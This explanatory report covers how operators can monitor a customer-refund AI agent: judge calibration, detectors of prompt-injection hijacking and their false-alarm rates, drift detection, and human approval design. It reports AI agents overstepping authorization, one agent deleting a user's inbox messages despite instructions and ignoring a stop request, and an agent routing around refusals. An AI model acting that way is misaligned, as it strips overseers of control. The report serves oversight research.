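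That is a lot of work, and the shop may do better without the correction. If employees simply labelled 1,100 random tasks and found 14 violations, the interval would be about 0.7% to 2.1%, which is narrower than the interval from the judge with the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge gives a more reliable estimate than human review alone. The judge is still useful to the shop because it finds about ten violations a day that nobody would otherwise have read.

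A method called PPI++ combines the two. It starts from the violation rate in the random sample that humans reviewed, then adjusts it if the judge flags a different share of the sample than of all tasks. Suppose the judge flags 3.5% of the 1,100 tasks in the sample but 3.0% of all tasks. The sample probably contains slightly too many violations, so the method lowers the estimate from 1.3% to about 1.1%. With this judge, the interval would shrink by only about a seventh.

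Finding 100 violations for the labelled set is hard when they are rare. The shop should not collect them from the judge's own flags, because that would leave out every violation the judge misses. It can use violations from random samples and past complaints, and plant others, though planted ones may be easier to spot. It should also check some of the tasks the judge passed. In *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in AI compilers, two people independently read 600 records that a filter had excluded and found four that belonged in the study. Based on that sample, the share of wrong exclusions could be as high as about 1.5%. In the shop's case, 600 passed tasks would contain only one or two missed violations.

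### Renewing the judge's error rates

A judge's error rates depend on whose work it labels as well as on the judge itself. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but correcting the judges' labels with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and the 95% intervals excluded the true difference.

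Something similar could happen when the shop's vendor replaces the model. Suppose the new agent breaks rules exactly as often as the old one but writes longer replies, and the judge now flags 3% of sound tasks instead of 2%. The share of all tasks flagged rises from 3% to 4%. If the shop still uses the judge's old error rates, its corrected estimate doubles to about 2.6%, and it may roll back a model that is no worse. The shop therefore needs new human labels after a change to the agent, the judge or the judge's instructions, and occasionally in between because customers' requests change too.

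Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates with their own intervals, and saying whether the estimate is corrected and where the labels came from. If the judge is poor, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than pick the correction that gives the best-looking result.

Some judges score the agent after every step so that the harness can stop a bad run early. Each check is another chance to flag a sound task. If each of ten steps had an independent 2% chance of a false flag, 18% of sound tasks would get one. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, set the limit for a whole run instead, using the highest score that each successful run reaches at any step. To keep false flags to 2% of successful runs with 95% confidence, their method needs at least 149 such runs with human labels. (The arithmetic is the same as for the clean sample: 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05.)

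### How well detectors of hijacked agents work

Base rates matter even more for attacks, which are presumably rarer than ordinary mistakes. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (October 2026) examined software that reads an agent's trace and flags runs in which a prompt injection has taken over the agent. They first reviewed eleven published evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples that also included normal data, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations did not test on data from a second source.

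They then ran their own tests on two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic runs in five areas, including email and banking. They took 2,294 recorded runs in which an attack succeeded and 392 without an attack from AgentDojo. They trained several detectors and also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether each action pursues a goal the user never set. They set the trained detectors' alarm thresholds using training data, as an operator would have to.

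The usual score in this field is AUROC, the same calculation as the discrimination score in the shop's baseline. Here it shows how well a detector ranks hijacked runs above sound ones. It doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but the share of alerts that are right does. These are results on AgentDrift:

| Detector | AUROC | Hijacked runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Alerts that are right if 2% of runs are hijacked |
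|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model of tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Model of the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Classifier of the trace's full text | 0.999 | 76% | None of 825 | At least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |

In the test set, where half the runs were hijacked, about 80% of the first detector's alerts would be correct. At a 2% attack rate, it raises twelve false alerts for every true one. Its accuracy at that rate also depends on the sound runs, with 11.7% of alerts correct if those runs are all ordinary and 3.9% if they all resemble attacks. The refund agent's traffic might include one hijack a day, or 0.1% of runs. The same detector would then raise over 190 alerts a day and catch the hijack about three times in four.

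The classifier in the third row scored well because of how the benchmark was made. The program that generated AgentDrift used different wording for sound and hijacked runs, and the classifier learned the wording. On AgentDojo its AUROC was 0.52, and every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The task was learnable, since the text classifier scored 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs, although there too it mostly learned fixed phrases in the attacks.

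The model of call order also did poorly with unfamiliar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, its score fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and it flagged 74% of sound runs instead of 4.5%. It lost its lead over the simple model when roughly half of the tool calls were unfamiliar, though hiding some tool names during training largely prevented this. An operator who gives an agent new tools should nevertheless assume the old alarm threshold is wrong until someone checks it.

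AlignmentCheck did carry over to AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.93 for both language models, which suggests the problem is training on one benchmark rather than the task itself. But at a 2% attack rate, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct with Llama and 32% with Claude. The Claude estimate is uncertain (the interval is 20% to 59%) because there were few sound runs.

The study covers one pair of benchmarks, in one direction, and no attackers who adapt to the detector. The trained detectors it tests are not the published ones, so it doesn't prove that any particular product fails. But it shows that an operator can't work out from a published AUROC how many alerts will be false. The operator can find out with fairly little effort by running a detector on its own recent traces, almost all of which are presumably sound, and having employees read the alerts. For at least half the alerts to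 be right at a 2% attack rate, a detector that catches 80% of hijacks can flag no more than 1.6% of sound runs. At a 0.1% attack rate, the limit is 0.08%. To measure the share of hijacks the detector catches, the operator needs to plant attacks in a test copy of the system.

### Failures that surface late or never

A customer who receives $80 by mistake has little reason to report it. Complaint counts therefore include only the failures that annoy people enough to write in, and an agent could lower its count by giving customers more than they are owed.

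In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) monitored a customer-service agent that issues refunds for Keeta, a food-delivery company owned by Meituan. No program could certify a whole conversation as correct, so an external AI model inspected conversations around the clock. It gave each one a suspicion score, then selected three groups for closer analysis: the most suspicious, the borderline ones, and some with low scores or of rare types, which could reveal new kinds of failure. The closer analysis did not use customers' ratings or the version of the agent that had handled the case. A separate reviewer had to confirm each failure, and low customer satisfaction alone never counted as a failure.

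Jiang and colleagues divide the number of confirmed failures by the total number of conversations, including those that nobody analysed. This gives a lower bound on the failure rate, provided the confirmations are right. The result also depends on effort, since an operator who analyses twice as many conversations will usually confirm more failures even if the agent hasn't changed. To compare versions, they instead used a fixed set of cases, on which the rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five updates. This is good evidence that the agent improved on those cases, but it is the company's own measurement and doesn't give the failure rate in deployment.

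The shop should record a failure discovered late under the date of the task, not the date of discovery. For example, a stolen card's owner might dispute a payment six weeks after the refund request. The shop might know of 12 failures among July's tasks by the end of July, and 21 by the end of September. July's early figure would look much better than May's final one only because there had been less time to discover July's failures. A fair comparison uses each month's count at the same age, such as 60 days after the month ends.

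An employee who reads a random sample of all tasks catches many of the failures that no one reports, because she can compare each refund with the photograph and the policy. Some traces won't contain enough information for her to decide. If she reads 1,000 and finds 5 violations and 20 unclear cases, the share of violations in the sample is between 0.5% and 2.5%, and the shop should report both figures. Dropping the 20 would assume that unclear cases are violations as often as clear ones, which seems optimistic.

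A photograph of somebody else's broken mug will fool the employee as well as the agent. The shop could choose a few dozen refunds at random each month, pay to have the items sent back, and inspect them. It could also phone a few dozen customers whose requests the agent refused and ask what happened.

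## Detecting a change in the agent's behaviour

A monthly failure rate is an average, so it can hide a change partway through the month. If the refund agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks for three weeks and in 3% during the fourth, the monthly figure is 1.5%, which looks like a slightly bad month. The shop needs to notice the jump before the fourth week ends.

### What can change

The requests, the agent's actions, its results and its environment can all drift from the baseline, and the shop has to look for each change in a different place.

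| What changes | Example | Where the shop could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The shop starts selling fresh food, and 8% of requests now concern spoiled fish | The mix of topics, languages and message lengths |
| Actions | The agent starts paying refunds before it has read the policy | Tool calls and their order; the share of cases passed to employees |
| Results | More refunds break the 30-day rule | Violations that reviewers find; refusals that employees overturn |
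| The world | A carrier begins to record parcels as delivered when they reach a pick-up point, so the 30 days start too early | Notices from carriers and regulators; complaints |

A change in the world is the hardest to notice, because the agent still does exactly what it did when the shop approved it. Its tool calls look normal, but some of its refusals are now wrong. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds that drift can also start in the documents a system retrieves, the feedback it receives and its refusal policy.

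Operators should check what a "drift detector" measures. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026), a company's preprint about its own product, reports a score of 0.83 for detecting drift in coding agents, where 0.5 is guessing. The product compares the user's prompts with sample sentences that describe good and bad habits. It does not check the agent's actions, so it would miss an agent that began deleting files in response to ordinary prompts.

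### Retesting after an announced change

When the vendor announces a new model or the shop edits the agent's instructions, the shop knows the date of the change and can test the new version before customers use it. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing every update on a fixed set of requests, so that versions can be compared, and on a fresh set that covers what customers have recently begun to ask.

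For the comparison they propose a simple statistic:

D = requests whose type of outcome changed ÷ requests tested

Suppose the shop runs its 200 baseline requests through both versions (the figures are invented).

| Old version's decision | New version refunds | New version refuses | New version passes to an employee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 112 | 5 | 3 | 120 |
| Refuse | 6 | 50 | 2 | 58 |
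| Pass to an employee | 2 | 1 | 19 | 22 |
| Total | 120 | 56 | 24 | 200 |

Both versions granted 120 refunds, so a dashboard that counts refunds would show no difference. But 19 requests ended differently, so D is 9.5%. An employee can read those 19 pairs of traces in an afternoon and decide which version was right in each. Abbas and colleagues point out that a change is not itself a failure, because the new version may have corrected old mistakes.

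D has several blind spots, including changes in the content of a decision when its type stays the same. If the old version refunded $15 for a broken mug and the new one refunds the whole $80 order, both count as refunds. Abbas and colleagues therefore want D used with a check of whether each decision is correct.

Chance variation can also inflate D. Suppose that on one request in ten, the agent is equally likely to give a refund or ask an employee. Two runs of the same version will then differ on about 5% of requests. The shop should first compare two runs of the old version, and attribute only differences beyond that level to the update.

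Even if D is zero on 200 requests, up to about 1.5% of similar requests, or 15 a day, could still end differently, by the rule for clean samples. *RADE* is a conceptual paper with no experiment, so it supports D by argument alone.

An update also makes the old baseline unusable. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that comparing a new model with its predecessor's baseline can cause spurious alarms or, worse, a false sense of coverage. They would suspend an agent as soon as its model version changes, discard the baseline and recent samples, and reinstate the agent only after a full new validation. They allow no exceptions for the two riskier of their three tiers. An organisation whose vendor keeps the old model available for a few months can avoid the interruption by running it until the new one passes.

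### Silent changes and the trouble with daily tests

Many changes happen at a time unknown to the people monitoring the agent. A vendor may alter a model without changing its name, or someone may post a trick on a forum. A team of clinicians and engineers, whose experiment is described below, found that product updates are often unannounced and that notices contain little information about how behaviour will differ.

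One way to find silent changes is to replay the same requests every night. The inputs are then constant, so a lasting difference must come from the model, the harness or a tool. *ProbeID* (2026) applied this idea to tools alone, sending the same calls to a collection of agents' tools over 77 days, and found seven whose behaviour drifted. A change in a tool's software typically appeared as a single lasting shift, whereas the services behind the tools could also fluctuate or move steadily away from their starting point. Replays can also raise false alarms, as when one further tool appeared to change only because something had changed on the measuring computer.

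A replay can't detect changes in what customers send, so the shop also has to watch live traffic. If it tests every evening, at the 5% level, whether the day's violation rate differs from the baseline, it will get a false alarm on about one day in twenty when nothing has changed. Over 30 such days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. After a few false alarms, employees may stop investigating.

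Testing all the data since launch every evening and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate above the usual 5%, which applies only to a single test at a sample size fixed beforehand. Stopping after a run without failures similarly distorts an estimated failure rate.

The shop could make each test stricter, but it would then miss more real changes. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) calculates how large a drop in accuracy must be for a monitor to detect it four times out of five. The monitor averages the last 20 answers of a system with 80% accuracy. With a single check, the drop must be about 24 percentage points. With 67 checks and an overall false alarm chance of 5%, it must be about 38 points.

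Methods for continuous monitoring use a stopping rule, which raises an alarm when a running statistic crosses a limit. Two numbers describe how well the rule works. The average run length is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm.

### The cumulative sum

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence that the rate has risen, and resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative.

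Suppose reviews put the refund agent's normal violation rate at 1%, and the shop wants to know if it rises to 3%. Each reviewed task changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier its result is at 3% than at 1%:

- a violation adds ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01) = 1.10
- a sound task subtracts 0.020, because ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99) = −0.020
- if the result is below zero, the score is set to zero

A short stretch of reviews might look like this:

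| Reviewed tasks | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | All sound | 0 |
| 21 | Violation | 1.10 |
| 22 to 51 | All sound | 0.49 |
| 52 | Violation | 1.58 |
| 53 to 62 | All sound | 1.38 |
| 63 | Violation | 2.48 |
| 64 to 200 | All sound | 0 |

The floor at zero prevents a good year from building up a large negative score, which could let the agent misbehave for months before the score recovered. The score therefore never has to rise by more than the alarm level to trigger an alarm.

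The shop sets the alarm at ln(10,000) = 9.21. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove that a limit chosen this way keeps false alarms to at most one per 10,000 reviewed tasks on average. If the rate does rise to 3%, the score gains on average

0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132 per task

and reaches 9.21 after about 700 tasks. That takes a week if employees review 100 tasks a day, and less than a day if the shop checks all 1,000. The difference for customers is large. With 100 reviews a day, the agent handles about 7,000 requests before the alarm and commits some 210 violations. With every task checked, it commits about 21. Checking everything requires an automated judge, so the 1% and 3% become rates of flagged tasks, and a change in the judge's errors can set off the alarm too.

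A burst triggers the alarm much sooner. Nine violations within about 40 tasks are enough by themselves.

The method works best for changes of roughly the size the shop planned for. If the rate jumps to 10%, the same score reaches the alarm after about 100 tasks, but a rise to only 2% takes over 2,000. The baseline also has to be about right. The score tends to fall when the true rate is below about 1.8%, so if the approved agent already breaks rules in 2% of tasks, the score will climb even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

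Shin and colleagues note that this alarm level can be very conservative for CUSUM, as it is here. If tasks are independent and the normal rate is exactly 1%, the average run length is about 1.6 million tasks rather than 10,000. An alarm at about 4.2 would then give one false alarm per 10,000 tasks and catch the rise to 3% in under 300 tasks. But independence is a doubtful assumption, and the higher level's guarantee doesn't need it. It requires only that the chance of a violation never exceeds 1% given everything that happened before. A shop with a long, stable record could reasonably set the alarm lower, but a newly released agent has no such record.

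### Betting against the baseline

The guarantee becomes easier to understand if the shop imagines a gambler who bets that the agent has got worse. He starts with $1. A violation triples his money, and a sound task costs him about 2% of it. If the violation rate is 1%, the game is fair, because his average return per dollar is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.9798 = 1

In a fair game, a gambler has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever turning $1 into $10,000. His wealth therefore measures the evidence against the baseline. Statisticians call this quantity an e-value. The 1 in 10,000 limit holds even if we check his wealth every day. Once the rate is 3%, he gains 4% per task on average.

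Nobody knows when a change will happen, so a new gambler with $1 joins at every task. CUSUM follows whichever gambler is richest (the score above is the logarithm of his wealth). The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up everybody's money. After n tasks the gamblers have brought in $n, and since the game is fair, they can't expect to hold more than that in total. If the alarm sounds when their total reaches $10,000, they must on average have brought in at least $10,000 by then, so the alarm takes at least 10,000 tasks on average to sound.

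Shin and colleagues base their e-detectors on this argument. At the same limit, adding up all the gamblers' money never raises the alarm later than following only the richest gambler. Shin and colleagues therefore prefer the Shiryaev–Roberts version, which uses the total, when normal behaviour fluctuates and nobody can calculate a tighter limit.

The argument assumes very little beyond a fair game. The shop doesn't need to know the exact probability distribution of what it measures, so the argument can also cover quantities such as a judge's score between 0 and 1. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as the first methods with a proven average run length for many such problems, as far as its authors know.

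Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no game ends with a margin above 80 points, and looked for a change from an average margin of −1 or worse to an average above +1. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

The shop can also watch for several sizes of rise at once. An average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the shop could average detectors built for rises to 2%, 3% and 10% and keep the same guarantee. The average would detect a rise to 3% at most about 80 tasks later than a detector built for 3% alone, and it would detect a rise to 2% or 10% sooner than that detector. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, notes that each of these basic detectors needs only constant memory and computation, so running several takes little of either.

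An average run length can mislead, however. Suppose a rule gives a false alarm on the first task half the time and otherwise waits until task 20,000. Its average is 10,000, but half of its users get a false alarm immediately. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors prevent this. With a limit of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first t tasks is at most t ÷ 10,000, so it is no more than 10% for the first 1,000.

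Time may be measured in reviewed tasks instead of days, so a limit of 10,000 tasks covers at least 100 days at 100 reviews a day, but only ten days if the shop reviews all 1,000 of its daily tasks. Raising the limit tenfold to 100,000 moves the alarm threshold on the CUSUM score from 9.21 to 11.51 and delays detection by only about 175 tasks.

### Detecting changes nobody specified

All these methods track a number that somebody has to choose. If the shop tracks only violations, it won't notice that the agent has become curt with customers. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way for the gambler to choose what to watch as he goes along.

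Before each new text or image arrives, the gambler uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed, for example that more reviews mention a restaurant's atmosphere. The program scores the new item on the feature he guessed had changed, then subtracts the average score of a calibration set, a small collection of items from before monitoring began. The difference determines whether he wins the bet. He can change his guess at every step, as long as he makes it before the item arrives and never sees the calibration set. One version of the gambler looks for patterns in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or image. Another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions. An ensemble averages the two.

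Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data, each time with a calibration set of only 30 items.

| Data | The change | Fastest detector |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rose from 52% to 88% | Language model's questions |
| Bird photographs | Birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%; in other streams, white crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Ensemble |
| Clinical notes drafted by an AI tool, with doctors' edits | A model update in a rheumatology department | Ensemble and embeddings |

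The betting detectors that adapted generally outperformed detectors with a fixed question. In the restaurant test, even a fixed detector designed to track atmosphere was slow, because it is hard to write a sentence whose embedding lies in exactly the right direction. The language model's questions worked best when a single identifiable feature had changed. They performed relatively poorly on the clinical notes, where the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts.

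The evidence is encouraging but comes from favourable conditions. Zhou and colleagues introduced large changes into the reviews and photographs themselves. The clinical notes came from the 60 days before and after an update whose date they knew, so the method has not yet detected an unknown change in live use. False alarms stayed within the intended rate in the tests, but the guarantee on that rate assumes that the items are independent and is only approximate when the calibration set is small.

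### When calibrated detectors fail

In a study published in November 2026, Şenol got much less encouraging results with older detectors. He had three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) keep track of budgets, stock and similar records, each through 30 conversations of 100 turns. Every turn included one question whose answer could be checked exactly. When the models had to work from the full transcript, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20.

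Signals that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers gave no useful warning of falling accuracy. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity score for repeated samples of the same reply rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that starts from a wrong stock figure can repeatedly produce coherent replies based on it. The shop therefore can't treat consistent, well-argued replies as evidence that the refunds are right.

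Şenol also gave the models a correct summary of the records at every turn, which prevented the collapse. In some conversations, he made the questions harder partway through. He developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. A CUSUM on accuracy caught the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on the coherence of the reasoning signalled a change in 11 of the Llama conversations and 16 of the Gemma ones, but also in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed.

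The original monitor failed partly because it averaged 20 turns and then skipped another 20, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. A later version without that delay caught 14 of 18 changes with Llama, but also gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged conversations, because its alarm threshold was still the one set for GPT-4o-mini. A shop that changes models should therefore expect to set the threshold again.

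The larger problem was too little data. In Şenol's simulations, a detector that watched one conversation detected 80% of accuracy drops only when they were about 50 points, but he was looking for changes of 10 to 30 points. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. This agrees with the CUSUM example, where detecting even a tripled violation rate takes about 700 tasks. The refund agent handles that many in a day, so the shop should pool its customers' requests and not expect to detect a gradual decline within a single conversation.

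Şenol's models are well behind current ones and the tasks are narrower than customer service, so the collapse may differ in size for a current customer service agent, though the sample-size arithmetic still applies.

### A baseline that is already getting worse

When Şenol's models worked from the full transcript, he couldn't set a sensible limit for most of the detectors that tracked accuracy. Those limits were supposed to come from conversations in which the questions stayed equally hard, but accuracy collapsed in those conversations too, so the data that defined normal behaviour included the decline.

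The refund agent could have the same problem on a longer timescale. Suppose the shop takes its baseline from the first month of use, and the violation rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% during that month as word of a trick spreads. The baseline is then 2%, so a detector designed to catch a tripling will be set to respond only as the rate approaches 6%.

A baseline that updates itself can hide a slow decline. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) distinguishes fixed limits, which are set from an initial period, from adaptive limits, which are set from a moving window of recent observations. Fixed limits suit stable behaviour, and adaptive limits suit systems that drift naturally. But if the refund agent's violation rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it is never more than 0.25 points above the average of the previous four weeks, even as it goes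 from 1% to 3% over 20 weeks. The shop could use adaptive limits for seasonal measures, such as the share of gift returns, and a fixed limit for violations.

People also have to check the baseline. Narayanan and Nagaraj set four conditions for a baseline: it must cover the agent's range of tasks, including edge cases and attacks; its samples must not vary too widely; there must be enough samples; and people must have judged at least 10% of them acceptable. The last condition is the most useful here because a consistently wrong agent can satisfy the other three.

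### Watching the path of actions

Monitoring only an agent's results can miss a change in how it gets them. *DriftGuard* (2026), which studies the effects of an agent's memory, separates drift in actions from drift in outcomes. It compares the agent's next action by the tool it chooses, the details it passes to the tool, and the sequence of calls it makes.

A wrong action can help the agent reach the right result. The refund agent might open a customer's other orders without authorization to see whether she often returns things, and then decide correctly about the jacket. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 runs in which agents had gone beyond what they were authorized to do. AI judges classified 85.4% of the first violations as steps that advanced the task, with no sign of a competing error. This percentage is uncertain because it depends on the AI judges, who hardly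 agreed on a related question about why the agents had overstepped.

Actions can also reveal a change sooner than violations can. Violations are rare and somebody has to recognize them, but a program can count actions in every trace without labels. Suppose the agent normally pays without reading the policy in 5% of tasks, and this rises to 15% after a silent update. A CUSUM set for that change, with the same alarm threshold of 9.21, needs about 130 tasks to detect it, which takes about three hours at 1,000 tasks a day.

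The shop could also track some of the features that Abbasi and colleagues used for their detectors, such as run length, the variety of tools used and the share of calls that change something. None of these depends on tool names, so renaming a tool doesn't trigger an alarm.

Narayanan and Nagaraj monitor the written reasoning in a similar way. Their program turns each piece of reasoning into an embedding and compares the average of the latest 100 embeddings with the baseline average.

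Their simulation also shows that such a monitor can easily raise too many false alarms if its limit is set by splitting 500 baseline samples into two halves and measuring how far apart the averages usually are. About 90% of healthy agents in the top risk tier exceeded this limit, when the intended share was 5%. The limit was too tight because an average of 100 samples, the number used in operation, fluctuates more than an average of 250. Drawing random groups of 500 and 100 from the baseline, to match the sizes used in operation, removed the problem.

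Monitoring the agent's path also flags many harmless changes, such as looking up the order before the policy.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm is evidence that something differs from the baseline, but the shop still has to find out what. The last time the CUSUM score was zero is a good estimate of when the change began. If that was Tuesday afternoon, an employee can read the traces from then on and check whether any software was updated around that time. The employee can also replay the fixed requests. If the agent still handles them as before, the cause is probably a change in what customers are sending or in the outside world.

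Detectors that describe the change in words need the same scrutiny. Zhou and colleagues warn that the feature a language model picks out may occur alongside the real cause without being the cause. In January, the shop's detector might report that more messages mention gifts, even though the violations come from a new carrier whose delivery dates the agent misreads.

An alarm also does not show whether the change is bad. After the model update in the rheumatology department, doctors less often restructured the AI tool's drafts or cut unnecessary content. This could mean that the drafts had improved or that the doctors had stopped reading them carefully. Counting edits could not settle which, but many of the rheumatologists said that the drafts had improved. Until the shop has its own explanation for a change, it should treat any failure rate or guarantee based on the old baseline as suspended,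 as Xie suggests, and restrict the agent if the possible harm is serious.

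## Deciding how much the agent may do without approval

An operator constantly has to decide which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's consent, and restricting the agent after an alarm is one case of this. Requiring consent for everything would be cautious, but it would take a lot of staff time, and reviewers would rarely see a forbidden action. Suppose employees had to approve four tool calls in each of the refund agent's 1,000 daily requests. At 30 seconds each, the 4,000 approvals would take 33 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than four people. If the agent attempts two forbidden refunds a day, as its baseline suggests, each of four reviewers would see about one every two days, among some 2,000 steps with nothing wrong.

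### Forms of human oversight

An operator can also watch the agent while it works, check its decisions afterwards, or have software call in a person under set conditions. The choice depends on how risky, reversible and fast the agent's actions are.

| Form | Suits | Main weakness | Use for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Rare actions that are costly or impossible to undo | Attention fades when there are many requests | Refunds above $100 |
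| Live supervision with the power to stop | Long tasks in which harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice | Useless if the action takes seconds | A two-hour job that refunds 300 customers whose parcels a carrier lost |
| Review afterwards | Frequent, cheap actions that the operator can reverse | The harm has already happened | A daily sample of small refunds and refusals |
| Escalation on set conditions | Routine work with some risky cases that software can recognise | Misses risks nobody wrote a condition for | A second refund on the same order |

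Guidance from Singapore's government gives four reasons to require approval: the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent's behaviour is unusual, or the user has set a boundary. The harness or the payment service should check for these conditions where possible, because an agent that misreads a case may also misjudge whether it needs help.

Requiring approval for every irreversible action would be too broad a rule for the refund agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which included nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, reports that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But the refund agent ends every request with such an email, so an employee would have to approve all 1,000 a day. The shop could instead let the agent send routine replies without approval and have software stop any message that contains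 another customer's address or order number.

The shop can also make an action easier to undo. If the payment service holds refunds until 6 p.m., an employee can cancel a wrong one before then. The shop can then review some refunds after the agent issues them instead of approving them first, though customers wait a few hours longer for their money.

A software limit controls fast actions better than a person watching a screen. Suppose the payment service accepts at most 60 automatic refunds an hour, each up to $100. If a trick for getting refunds spreads overnight, the company can lose no more than $6,000 an hour until somebody notices.

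The control that stops an agent has to be outside the agent, so that it works even if the agent ignores instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. An employee should therefore be able to suspend the refund agent's payment account. The agent could still answer questions about the refund policy while the account is suspended.

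### How people respond to permission requests

People who approve many requests tend to stop paying attention to them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its coding agent. Most of the evidence on agents comes from software developers, who were the first to use them heavily.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The volunteers were describing their own behaviour, so the true level of care is probably lower.

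Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. For example, an employee who has approved 200 refunds for broken mugs may still think such refunds need checking.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee turned down several of a coding agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. If an employee rejects a $180 refund, the shop should tell the agent whether it may offer a smaller one, and have the payment service block any refund that isn't allowed.

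Even experienced developers can take shortcuts when they check an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, where the authors also worked. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, monitored its work and reviewed the result. But some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The sample is too small and too concentrated in one company to show how common this is. An employee in the shop would make the same mistake by approving a refund because the payment service accepts the date and amount, although neither shows that the mug was broken.

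Anthropic directly tested how many bad actions people let through, which interviews can't measure, and the website Hyrax reports the results. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The share the testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure is weaker evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably harmless. If 99% of the refund agent's proposals were correct, a perfectly attentive employee would approve 99% of them. Users don't approve everything, since they reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Hyrax. They may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, or the plans may need more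 correction.

Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. An operator would also need to know how many harmless actions the classifier blocks. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

People can also reduce the number of requests by setting rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second left the decisions to an AI reviewer. A third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

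Standing rules reduced approval requests from 18 to about 11 per person. But the people who set them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that judged each action (95% interval 8 to 32), and about 15 points fewer than the AI reviewer (3 to 26). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they often said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

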